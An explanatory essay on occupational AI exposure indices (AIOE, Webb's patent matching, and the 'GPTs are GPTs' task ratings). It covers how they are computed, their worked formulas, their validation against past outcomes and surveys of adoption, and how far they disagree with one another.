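# Occupational AI exposure indices as a method for forecasting effects on jobs

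## What an exposure index measures and how one is put together

An occupational AI exposure index gives each occupation a score for the extent to which AI could do or speed up its work. Three indices have shaped most of the research: the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans; Michael Webb's comparison of job descriptions with patent texts; and the task ratings in "GPTs are GPTs" by Eloundou and co-authors.

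Governments and international bodies now rely on AI exposure indices. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) names the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum among their users. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) presented exposure categories alongside its ten-year employment projections in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, but warned that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline." Many readers still want a forecast from these numbers, so it matters what goes into them.

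### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Nearly every index builds on labor economists' task-based view of work, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and a technology acts on particular tasks, not on the job as a whole. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a shirt company that needs design, knitting, accounting and sales done. For each task, the company must choose among people, machines with human operators, software and robots.

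Autor, Levy and Murnane formalized the task-based view of jobs in 2003 to explain how computers had changed work. Computers had taken over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and had made people more productive at analysis and at dealing with other people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the same view to AI using the example of teaching. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a teacher is less exposed than someone whose entire job can be done remotely.

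Applying this to a whole economy requires a list of what people do in every job. In the United States that list is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor. Mouchel and colleagues' index still uses version 30.2, from February 2026, which covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about twenty tasks per occupation. The newer release 31.0 has 18,838 task statements. Workers in each occupation and occupational experts supply most of O\*NET's ratings.

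O\*NET's tasks are sentences written separately for each occupation, while its abilities and work activities come from fixed lists that are the same for every occupation. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, shows the difference with child care workers and data entry keyers. Child care workers had 20 tasks and data entry keyers had nine, with none in common, so the tasks cannot be compared directly. But both occupations had a rating for the work activity "assisting and caring for others", which was 84 out of 100 for child care workers and 4 for data entry keyers.

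Any such list covers only the tasks that exist when it is compiled, so an index built on it leaves out new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines offsets automation. O\*NET does collect "emerging tasks," but version 30.2 contains only 328 of them, some of which are revisions of old tasks (O\*NET, *Data Dictionary*, 2026).

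### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Drafting a contract, one of a lawyer's tasks, has high *exposure* if AI could write the contract or help the lawyer write it much faster at the same quality. Several indices set the threshold for "much faster" at half the time. Exposure measures what AI could do, so it would be just as high if no lawyer used it.

*Adoption* is actual use. A law firm might hold back from using AI because a client forbids it, or because a partner has to check every clause anyway. Anthropic found a gap between exposure and adoption in pharmacy work. Eloundou and co-authors had rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic thinks that rating is correct but had not observed anyone using Claude for the task.

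A firm that adopts the tool can use it in two ways. Under *automation*, AI does the task in place of a person. For example, a sales manager types in the terms and the software sends a finished contract, with no lawyer involved. Under *augmentation*, AI helps a person do the task faster or better. For example, a lawyer asks for a first draft, corrects it, and finishes in one hour instead of three.

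*Displacement* is a fall in demand for workers in an occupation because AI does some of their work. It occurs at the level of the occupation, so it can't be identified by studying a single task such as contract drafting. Whether AI automates a task or augments the worker does not by itself determine whether displacement follows. If AI takes over contract drafting, lawyers may spend the time on negotiation instead, and the firm keeps them all. If AI helps lawyers draft three times as fast but clients want no more contracts than before, the firm needs fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on demand and on the rest of the job, and exposure scores include neither. BLS states that its categories do not separate automation from augmentation and do not estimate adoption, worker replacement or productivity.

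### From tasks to a number

To build an exposure index, researchers pick a unit of work, score each unit for its exposure to AI, weight the scores by each unit's importance in the occupation, and average them. They then convert the result to standard occupation codes so that it can be matched with data on employment and wages.

Choosing a smaller unit adds detail but takes more effort to rate. AIOE uses abilities, "GPTs are GPTs" uses tasks, and an index from Microsoft researchers uses work activities. O\*NET has 52 abilities and nearly 19,000 task entries, so a panel can judge the abilities in an afternoon. But abilities are coarse. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023) gives the example of "information ordering," which covers both designing a database and alphabetizing a library's files. Work activities have the same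 weakness. Blinder found that O\*NET rated "communicating with persons outside the organization" as important for telemarketers, whose communication is all by phone. A formula that takes this rating as a sign of face-to-face work would misclassify them, an error a human reader would catch.

Researchers have based the scores on ratings by crowd workers, AI specialists and language models, and on patent texts and records of chatbot use. A score may be a yes or no, a grade, or a number between 0 and 1.

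O\*NET provides the data for the weights. It labels a task "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its mean importance rating is 3 or more, and "supplemental" otherwise. It also records how often people do the task, on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more." Mouchel and colleagues use such answers to estimate the share of working time each task takes. Anthropic had Claude estimate the time shares.

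With *n* tasks in an occupation, *w* for the weight of each and *s* for its score, exposure is

*E* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = 1.

Suppose a lease administrator's job has three tasks. AI can draft leases on its own, so that task scores 1. Posting rent payments scores 0.5, because AI would first need a connection to the company's accounts. Inspecting apartments scores 0.

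| Task | Weight (share of working time) | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting leases | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Posting rent payments | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Inspecting apartments | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure of the occupation** | 1.0 | | **0.6** |

If the builder had weighted the three tasks equally, the score would have been 0.5, even with the same judgments about what AI can do.

The 0.6 means that tasks AI could speed up fill about 60% of working time, after a discount for the one that needs extra software. It does not mean that AI will do 60% of the work or that 60% of lease administrators will lose their jobs. The calculation also leaves out how tasks depend on one another. If nobody may sign a lease until someone has inspected the apartment, faster drafting may not get many more leases signed. BLS lists this as a limitation of all five indices it combines, none of which accounts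 for bottlenecks or dependencies between parts of a job.

Converting scores to standard occupation codes adds some guesswork. O\*NET divides some occupations more finely than the official statistics do, so builders average several scores into one. Other occupations have no score. When BLS mapped its five sources onto 831 occupations, 211 of the 4,155 pairs of source and occupation had no score. BLS filled these gaps with predictions based on the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

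### Absolute and relative scores

The lease administrator's 0.6 is an absolute score, which means it can be interpreted without comparing it to other occupations' scores. Septiandri and colleagues publish absolute scores. They matched tasks to AI patents and counted 16 of the 25 tasks of cardiovascular technologists as affected, which gives a score of 0.64.

A relative score gives an occupation's position among the others. BLS uses the percentile rank, which is the share of occupations with a lower score. Another common choice is the number of standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. If the average occupation scored 0.3 and the standard deviation were 0.15, the lease administrator's score of 0.6 would be two standard deviations above average. If the average were 0.8, the same score would count as low exposure.

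So "high exposure" can mean that AI could help with most of a job, or only that it could help with more of this job than of others. Medical transcriptionists are a good case. They rank among the 20 most affected occupations in Septiandri and colleagues' list, yet the count is 6 tasks out of 15, a score of 0.40. By rank they are near the top, while by share of tasks most of the job is untouched. (Even that share rests partly on a relative judgment, since a task counted as affected only if its similarity to the nearest patent passed the 90th percentile.)

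A second drawback of ranks for forecasting is that they don't show whether exposure has risen overall. If progress in AI doubled every occupation's absolute score, every rank would stay the same. BLS uses ranks because they make it possible to combine indices that come in different units.

Anthropic looks for effects on unemployment by comparing workers in the top quarter of exposure with the least exposed. It assumes that any effect will reach the most exposed workers first, but acknowledges that an absolute threshold might work better if AI advances quickly. Ranking occupations by exposure is enough to decide which ones to watch. Estimating how many jobs are at stake requires an absolute score and a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the estimate a great deal.

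### Earlier scores and how they fared

The best-known cut-off in this literature is 0.7, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which predates the current indices. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, giving each a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They then trained a statistical classifier on these labels, using nine O\*NET variables for things that machines did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerization. Occupations above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment.

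Frey and Osborne described these occupations as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two," and did not try to forecast the future mix of occupations. They tested whether their classifier could reproduce the researchers' own labels for occupations left out of its training. It scored well (0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the test did not measure whether the labels themselves were right.

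Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They related Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the tasks that individual workers reported in an international survey, then predicted a probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted probability of 70% or higher. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks could do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact.

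Better information about tasks probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 47% to 9%. Predictions from a regression tend to bunch toward the middle, so fewer people fall above a 70% threshold. Still, two teams that started from the same expert labels got headline numbers that differed by a factor of five. Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their own figure as expected job losses.

There is no record of outcomes for either study, but there is one for research on offshoring, the movement of jobs to other countries, whose methods Frey and Osborne had built on. Blinder used O\*NET descriptions to rate 817 occupations from 0 to 100, according to whether the work had to happen at a particular place in the United States and whether the worker had to be near colleagues. Computer programmers got 100 and bookkeeping clerks 84. Depending on the cut-off, 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially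 offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. Blinder did not estimate how many would actually move, and called the scale "ordinal, not cardinal", meaning that it ranked occupations without measuring the distances between them.

A decade later, as Anthropic notes, most of the jobs in that vulnerable quarter had kept growing. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) compared Blinder's scores with Census data on job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. The scores did predict remote work. Occupations that Blinder had rated as easy to offshore had more people working from home by 2017, and the share had risen most in those with the highest scores. Blinder was right about which work could be done remotely, but much of it moved to people's homes within the United States.

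Ozimek's result doesn't rule out that some occupations would have grown even faster without offshoring, and it covers only ten years, the short end of Blinder's horizon. But using the scores in 2007 to rank occupations by future job losses would have worked no better over that decade than ranking them at random.

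## Scoring occupations from worker abilities and from patent texts

AIOE and Webb's index both predate ChatGPT. Felten, Raj and Seamans based AIOE on the abilities an occupation calls for, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. Webb based his index on how closely the wording of job descriptions matches that of AI patents. Neither index relies on anyone's judgment of whether AI could do a given task. Researchers still use both. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), for example, uses AIOE to look for signs of upheaval in employment.

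### Building AIOE from abilities

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Strategic Management Journal, 2021), Felten, Raj and Seamans start from ten uses of AI, which they call applications. Two involve games: abstract strategy games such as chess, and real-time video games. Three involve images: recognizing objects in them, answering questions about them, and creating new ones. Four involve language: reading comprehension, translation, speech recognition, and language modeling, which means predicting or imitating human language. The tenth is recognizing instrumental music tracks. They took the list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit that compiled statistics on AI progress, and kept the applications with measured progress since 2010.

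The next step connects the ten applications to O\*NET's 52 abilities. Felten and colleagues surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the answers to give each of the 520 pairs of application and ability a relatedness score *x* between 0 and 1. The exposure *A* of ability *j* is the sum of its ten scores:

*A*ⱼ = *x*₁ⱼ + *x*₂ⱼ + … + *x*₁₀ⱼ

An ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to each of the ten applications has an exposure of 5. All applications count equally, so the two kinds of game together can add twice as much to an ability's exposure as language modeling can.

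O\*NET rates how important each ability is in an occupation, on a scale up to 5, and how prevalent it is, on a scale up to 7. Felten and colleagues divide each rating by its maximum and multiply the two results to get the ability's weight. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a prevalence of 4.88, which gives a weight of 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has a prevalence of 0 for them, so it drops out. With *L* for prevalence and *I* for importance, an occupation's score is the weighted average

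AIOE = (*A*₁*L*₁*I*₁ + … + *A*₅₂*L*₅₂*I*₅₂) ÷ (*L*₁*I*₁ + … + *L*₅₂*I*₅₂)

A hypothetical occupation needs only two abilities, written comprehension (exposure 6, weight 0.72) and finger dexterity (exposure 2, weight 0.10). Its score is (6 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.10) ÷ 0.82, or 5.51. A second occupation with the same abilities but the weights swapped scores 2.49. The exposure of each ability is the same in both occupations, so the scores differ only because of what the jobs require.

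Finally, Felten and colleagues average the results to get scores for 774 standard occupations, then rescale the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A negative AIOE therefore means below-average exposure, not that AI makes the work harder.

### What the division does to surgeons

Dividing by the total weight matters most for occupations that need many abilities. Suppose the first invented occupation also needed arm-hand steadiness, with an exposure of 2 and a weight of 0.70. The weighted sum would rise from 4.52 to 5.92, but the average would fall from 5.51 to 3.89.

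This happens to surgeons. Felten and colleagues report ranks for surgeons and physicists both ways:

| Occupation | Rank by undivided sum | Rank after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 3rd (3.28 standard deviations above the mean) | 387th (0.05 below) |
| Physicists | 4th (3.14 above) | 61st (1.35 above) |

Surgeons draw on cognitive, physical, psychomotor and sensory abilities, while physicists rely on fewer abilities, most of them cognitive. Without the division, an occupation could get a high score just because O\*NET lists many abilities as important for it.

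However, this correction counts reasoning only as a share of a surgeon's job, so the score no longer reflects how much reasoning the job requires or how much AI could help with it. For displacement, the average is probably still the better guide, because a hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still needs someone to operate. The undivided sum might be better for estimating how much use surgeons could make of AI.

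Cognitive abilities account for most of the variation in scores. Slaughterers and meat packers need manual dexterity, much as surgeons do, but little deductive reasoning, and they have the tenth-lowest score. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores, and dancers have the lowest.

Sensory abilities such as vision and hearing come second to cognitive ones. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the weighted abilities of both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of AIOE and the technicians at the 68th. Sensory abilities make up 91% of the remainder for accountants but only 53% for the technicians, whose other abilities are physical or psychomotor. AIOE therefore roughly measures how much of an occupation consists of thinking and perceiving.

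### How Felten and colleagues checked the index

Felten and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear benchmark to compare AIOE with. They ran several checks instead.

Felten and colleagues checked whether the relatedness scores depended on the raters' education. They looked separately at respondents with graduate degrees and at those with degrees in computer science or engineering, and the scores stayed consistent. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect lay misunderstandings of the technology. But they are still opinions about relatedness, which only loosely indicate what AI can do. A rater could reasonably consider chess closely related to deductive reasoning, even though a chess program cannot reason about a tax return. In *AI and jobs*, a review of exposure measures, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) add that such general perceptions may oversimplify what a job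 requires.

Felten and colleagues also tried other sets of applications, and the index changed little. They explain that all ten applications relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities, so almost any selection gives a similar ranking. The check is therefore weaker than it looks, because it cannot show the effect of applications missing from the list, such as writing software and handling physical objects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's project had also been less active since 2017.

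Job postings provided the only outside evidence. Employers were more likely to ask for AI skills in postings for occupations with a higher AIOE, and the correlation was strong, so AI does seem relevant to the occupations that score high on the index. But employers ask for AI skills when they want to hire people who can build or use AI, which is a sign of demand for labor. The correlation can't show whether the same employers need fewer people for the rest of the work.

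A last check found that AIOE was fairly stable when O\*NET revised its descriptions over short to medium periods. None of the four checks compared the relatedness scores with measurements of what AI systems could do. A 2018 version of the method included recorded AI progress from 2010 to 2015, but Felten and colleagues dropped this from AIOE because they wanted a forward-looking measure. The formula therefore has no term for how well any application works, so a better translation system does not change any score.

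### Reweighting AIOE for language models

Four months after ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted the index. They put a weight α in front of each relatedness score,

*A*ⱼ = α₁*x*₁ⱼ + α₂*x*₂ⱼ + … + α₁₀*x*₁₀ⱼ

and set it to 1 for language modeling and 0 for the other nine applications. (The original index amounts to setting every α to 1.) They soon followed with a paper that also covered image generation, *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023).

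The language-model scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the original ones, but the top of the ranking changes substantially. Only four of the original 20 most exposed occupations are still in the top 20. Telemarketers come first, and the number of college-teaching occupations in the top 20 rises from one to 14. The correlation can still be high because, across hundreds of occupations, it depends mostly on the wide gap between office work and manual work. Anyone using the index to pick out the few occupations most at risk would get quite different answers from the two versions.

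The reweighting also used the relatedness scores from the original survey. It changed which application counted but added no information about how capable language models had become.

Felten and colleagues do not predict whether AI will augment or automate the work, even for telemarketers. They imagine software that listens to a call and suggests replies, but also bots that make the calls.

### Matching job descriptions to patents

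Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, scores occupations using patent texts instead of raters. If inventors are patenting ways to do a task in a job description, technology for that task probably exists or is being developed. Webb measures the overlap between patents and job descriptions in five steps.

1. Select AI patents from Google's public patent data, by searching for terms such as "neural network."
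2. Extract pairs of a verb and its object from the patents' titles. A title about diagnosing diseases gives the pair (diagnose, disease). Each pair's frequency is its share of all the pairs extracted.
3. Group the nouns with WordNet, a database that arranges words into broader and narrower concepts, so that a patent about one disease can match a task about another.
4. Extract pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions in the same way, and give each one the frequency of the matching pair in the patents.
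5. Average these frequencies over the occupation, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more in it.

Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* describes an analysis of 16,400 patents and 8,000 verb-object pairs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the analysis matched this patent material to about 18,000 task descriptions from 964 occupations.

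Webb prints part of the calculation for precision agriculture technicians, who use satellite positioning and sensor data to help manage farmland. He multiplies the scores by 100 to make them easier to read. For the six tasks he prints, the weighted scores add up to 0.1341 and the weights to 0.55, so the weighted average is 0.1341 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.24. This means a typical verb-noun pair from these tasks corresponds to about 0.24% of the pairs in AI patent titles.

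The score of 0.24 covers only six of the technicians' 22 tasks, so it is not final. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives a mean of 0.42 across occupations and a range from 0 to 1.49. The six tasks would be below average, but the other 16 could raise or lower the result. Even a complete score would only show how the technicians compare with other occupations, unlike the lease administrator's 0.6, which is not a relative score.

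Anyone can look up which word pairs produced a high score, so the method is easier to inspect than newer ones that compare whole sentences using a neural network. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that two words carry little context, and that a keyword search can miss AI patents or pick up irrelevant ones. Frequency is also an odd measure of capability, because a hundred patents for mediocre ways to classify images raise a score more than one patent for a system that does an entire task well.

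### Testing the method on robots and software

Unlike AIOE, Webb's index has been tested against past changes in employment and wages. Webb applied the same procedure to patents for industrial robots and for software, then compared changes between 1980 and 2010 in occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. The ranges below cover his different estimates.

| Technology | Fall in employment share, 25th to 75th percentile | Fall in wages, 25th to 75th percentile |
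|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9–18% | 8–14% |
| Software | 7–11% | 2–6% |

This is a much better record than that of Blinder's offshoring scores, which showed no relationship with later job growth. It suggests that patent texts can identify the occupations a technology will hurt, at least when the technology mainly replaces people.

The figures do not show that robots and software caused the declines. Occupations with high robot exposure differed from others in many ways. Factory workers, for example, also faced growing import competition in those decades. Statistical controls remove only the influences that a researcher has measured. Causation could also run the other way, if inventors concentrated on work that was expensive or that companies were already trying to cut. And an occupation's share of employment can fall even as its number of jobs rises, if other occupations grow faster.

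By 2019 economists already knew that robots and software, the two test cases, had replaced workers in many tasks. A method that does well on both may still fail on a technology that mostly makes people more productive.

### Projecting AI's effect on wage inequality

Webb found that AI patents, unlike those for robots and software, match the tasks of highly skilled workers. If exposure lowers wages, AI should therefore narrow the gap between high and low earners. He projected that the 90:10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, would fall by 4% or 9%, depending on which of the historical relationships he applied to AI. He expected no effect on the top 1%, which is consistent with his finding that exposure rises with wages but dips slightly for the best-paid occupations.

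To predict wages from the scores, Webb had to assume that AI would substitute for workers in the long run as robots and software had. The patents show which tasks inventors are working on, but not whether AI will substitute for workers, so the direction of the wage effect comes entirely from the historical cases. Webb recognizes that automating some of an occupation's tasks can raise demand for the occupation. If AI instead makes highly paid people more productive, the same exposure scores would imply that inequality rises. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite later researchers who consider this possible.

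The projection is also dated. Webb last revised the paper in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, so the patents it uses mostly describe systems for recognizing patterns and making predictions. Newer patents would only partly help, because companies keep some inventions secret and publish others without patenting them. General-purpose language models are also hard to match with particular jobs using patent titles, since a model can draft a contract even if no title mentions contracts.

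### How far the two indices agree

AIOE and Webb's index rank occupations in substantially different orders, even though both are supposed to measure exposure to AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) tested whether a single underlying factor could explain six exposure measures, including these two. Webb's index had a loading of 0.07 on the common factor, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the factor left more than 99% of the index's variation unexplained. The paper concludes that Webb's index measures a different concept and treats it separately. Similarly, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that its new index had a rank correlation of 0.80 with AIOE but only 0.31 with Webb's.

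Using patents does not by itself explain the difference. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) also matched patents to job tasks, and found no correlation between its scores and Webb's AI scores. It selected patents by official classification code instead of by keyword, covered a much broader set of technologies, and used a different matching algorithm. Such choices evidently affect the ranking a great deal, and Webb's historical test supports only the ones he made.

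Both approaches did pass one test by other economists. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2020), in *AI and Jobs*, studied nearly all US online job vacancies from 2010 to 2018. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used Webb's scores, an earlier version of Felten and colleagues' index and a third measure. Workplaces whose occupations were more exposed on either of the first two later advertised more AI jobs. They also cut hiring for other positions, which is some evidence of substitution. But across whole occupations and industries, Acemoglu and colleagues found no discernible relationship between AI exposure and growth in employment or wages. The pattern Webb found for robots and software over three decades had not appeared for AI by 2018.

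## Rating tasks with people and GPT-4, and checking the ratings

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) directly assesses whether AI could do the tasks in O\*NET, which abilities and patent titles don't show. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A shorter version appeared in *Science* in 2024. Mouchel and colleagues call the resulting scores the dominant benchmark and note that economists were still using them for employment research in 2026.

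### The rubric and the raters

Raters judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. There were three main labels:

- E1: the model alone could halve the time, through an interface such as ChatGPT. Translating a text is an example.
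- E2: the model alone could not, but software built on top of it could. An example is a tool that summarizes all earlier cases in an area of law and drafts a research memo.
- E0: neither could. Repairing factory equipment is an example.

(Tasks that depend on images had a separate label, which Eloundou and colleagues merged into E2.)

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary." They set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. A task above the threshold may still need a person. For example, prescribing allergy medication counts as E2, although a doctor must make the final decision.

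Human raters labeled some of O\*NET's tasks and its 2,087 detailed work activities, which are short descriptions that several occupations can share. The authors labeled the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed GPT models' outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest. GPT-4 labeled all 19,265 tasks, each paired with its occupation. The authors had tuned GPT-4's prompt to increase agreement with a sample of human labels, so the two sets of ratings are not fully independent.

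The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. The activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to casino cashiers, who cash checks in person, and to online merchants, who work entirely on a computer, so a single label cannot be right for both. Eloundou and colleagues collected extra labels for tasks where disagreement was large.

### Three measures from the same labels

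The three exposure measures differ only in the integration weight, which is how much each E2 task counts. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0.

| Measure | Integration weight | Score of the ten-task job | US workers with at least half their tasks exposed (human ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 0.2 | about 3% |
| Beta | 0.5 | 0.4 | about 19% |
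| Zeta | 1 | 0.6 | about 49% |

The choice of measure changes the headline figure by a factor of 16, even though the task ratings stay the same. The *Science* version gives 1.8% for language models with simple interfaces and just over 46% when complementary software is included.

The 19% figure is easy to misread because beta gives each E2 task half weight. A job made up of ten E2 tasks has a beta of 0.5 and so counts as half exposed, even though ChatGPT alone would not halve the time for any of them. Alpha covers what the model could do by itself in 2023, while zeta also covers what it could do if someone built all the software the raters could imagine. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when, or whether, that software would be built.

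### How well people and GPT-4 agreed

On alpha, the human and GPT-4 labels match for 80.8% of tasks. But people and GPT-4 each marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, and two raters who each marked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither marked. The correlation between the two sets of labels, which corrects for this, is only 0.22. The published figures imply that GPT-4 assigned E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had labeled E1.

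The results for zeta are much better. People and GPT-4 gave the same label to 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation is 0.65. GPT-4 agreed with people on about nine in ten of the tasks they had marked as exposed. They largely agreed on which tasks AI could speed up at all, but disagreed on which ones needed extra software, and alpha depends entirely on that distinction.

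Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of the errors, and Eloundou and colleagues report that the human and GPT-4 ratings agree closely on beta at the occupation level. The two sets of ratings still differ at the extremes. Zeta is 100% for 86 occupations in GPT-4's ratings and for 15 in the human ratings. GPT-4 also labeled every task of mathematicians E1, which gives them an alpha of 100%, whereas no occupation had an alpha above 76.5% in the human ratings.

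Even labels that agree could be wrong. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done. GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the examples in it. Two slightly different prompts produced alpha labels with a correlation of only 0.61. Eloundou and colleagues also doubt whether occupations divide neatly into tasks, since some tasks depend on others and some necessary skills may appear in no task description. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if occupations can't be divided this way.

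### Rating the tasks again for AI agents

The 2023 ratings are based on far weaker systems than today's. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. If a task involved a longer document or a search for current facts online, it counted under the rubric as needing extra software. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so many E2 tasks would be E1 today under the same definitions.

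In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues at MIT published new ratings from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their rubric assumes an AI agent that can plan, browse the web, fill in forms and work with email, documents and spreadsheets. For each task, the models received passages from news and research, as well as facts about the occupation's working conditions. The models had to split each task into steps and base its label on the steps that take the most time.

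GPT-4 had labeled 13.5% of tasks E1, and six of the seven new models gave more tasks that label. GPT-4 had labeled 41.4% of tasks E2, but the new models put only 12% to 24% there. Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In one version of the index, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

The number of exposed workers can be higher or lower under the new ratings than under the old ones, depending on the integration weight. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. The middle column weights the seven models equally, and the last column weights them to fit records of Claude use.

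| Integration weight | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings, equal average | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both 2026 versions give higher counts of exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when extra software gets no credit, but far lower counts when it gets full credit. The integration weight has so much influence because many occupations have a large block of E2 tasks, and they cross the "half exposed" line together as the weight rises. The ten-task job, for example, scores 0.2 + 0.4 × the integration weight, so it reaches the line at a weight of 0.75.

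Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a value judgment that no data can settle. That seems right for an index of exposure today. In a forecast for a particular year, however, the weight stands for the share of E2 tasks for which working software will exist by then, which can be observed once the year arrives. Nobody knows that share in advance, but it should rise over time and vary between tasks, so a weight of one half for every task is at best a placeholder.

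The rubric, the models and the prompt all changed between the 2023 and 2026 columns, so the gap between them does not measure AI progress. The prompt's added passages, facts about working conditions and instruction to split up the task lowered the number of workers above the line from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, using the equal average at a weight of 0.5. The seven models are fairly small, and Mouchel and colleagues suspect that this led to cautious ratings of what larger systems can do. No outside experts have checked the labels.

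### Agreement between indices

Published comparisons of AIOE with the task ratings seem to contradict each other. Eloundou and colleagues regressed their scores on a 2018 version of Felten, Raj and Seamans' index and seven other measures, including Webb's three scores and two for routine work. In five of the six regressions, the 2018 index had no detectable link with their scores once the other measures were held constant. But Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, found a correlation of 0.83 between GPT-4's beta ratings and the 2021 AIOE across 780 occupations.

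Both results can be true. As with the two versions of AIOE, the simple correlation mostly reflects the gap between desk work and manual work. The regressions already account for that gap with measures of manual work and exposure to robots, so AIOE can only help explain differences between similar occupations, such as accountants and lawyers, and there it adds almost nothing. The results may also differ because the index changed, since the 2018 version used recorded AI progress and the 2021 version did not.

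*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* supports this explanation. It condenses 232 O\*NET attributes into a single scale that runs from physical to cognitive work and contains no information about AI. The scale has a rank correlation of 0.91 with AIOE. The paper also reports that ratings by GPT-4 and three newer language models correlate with one another above 0.88, and that all four sets of ratings share a common factor with AIOE.

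Agreement between the indices is not independent confirmation, partly because AIOE and the task ratings both draw on O\*NET, as Yu points out. Much of their agreement is about which jobs are desk jobs, and a forecaster could identify those without an AI index.

### Checking the scores against use at work

Surveys of workers can test the ratings without depending on raters. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used survey responses from nearly 14,000 US workers, collected in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation, marked the ones they did, and then marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

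Bick and colleagues report that exposure scores predict between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. The figure depends heavily on the score:

| Exposure score | Variation in adoption explained |
|---|---|
| AIOE (2021) | 52.9% |
| Zeta | 49.6% |
| Beta | 40.2% |
| Webb's AI score | 22.8% |
| Alpha | 4.5% |

(A 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock for suitability for machine learning explains only 0.6%, which falls outside the stated range.)

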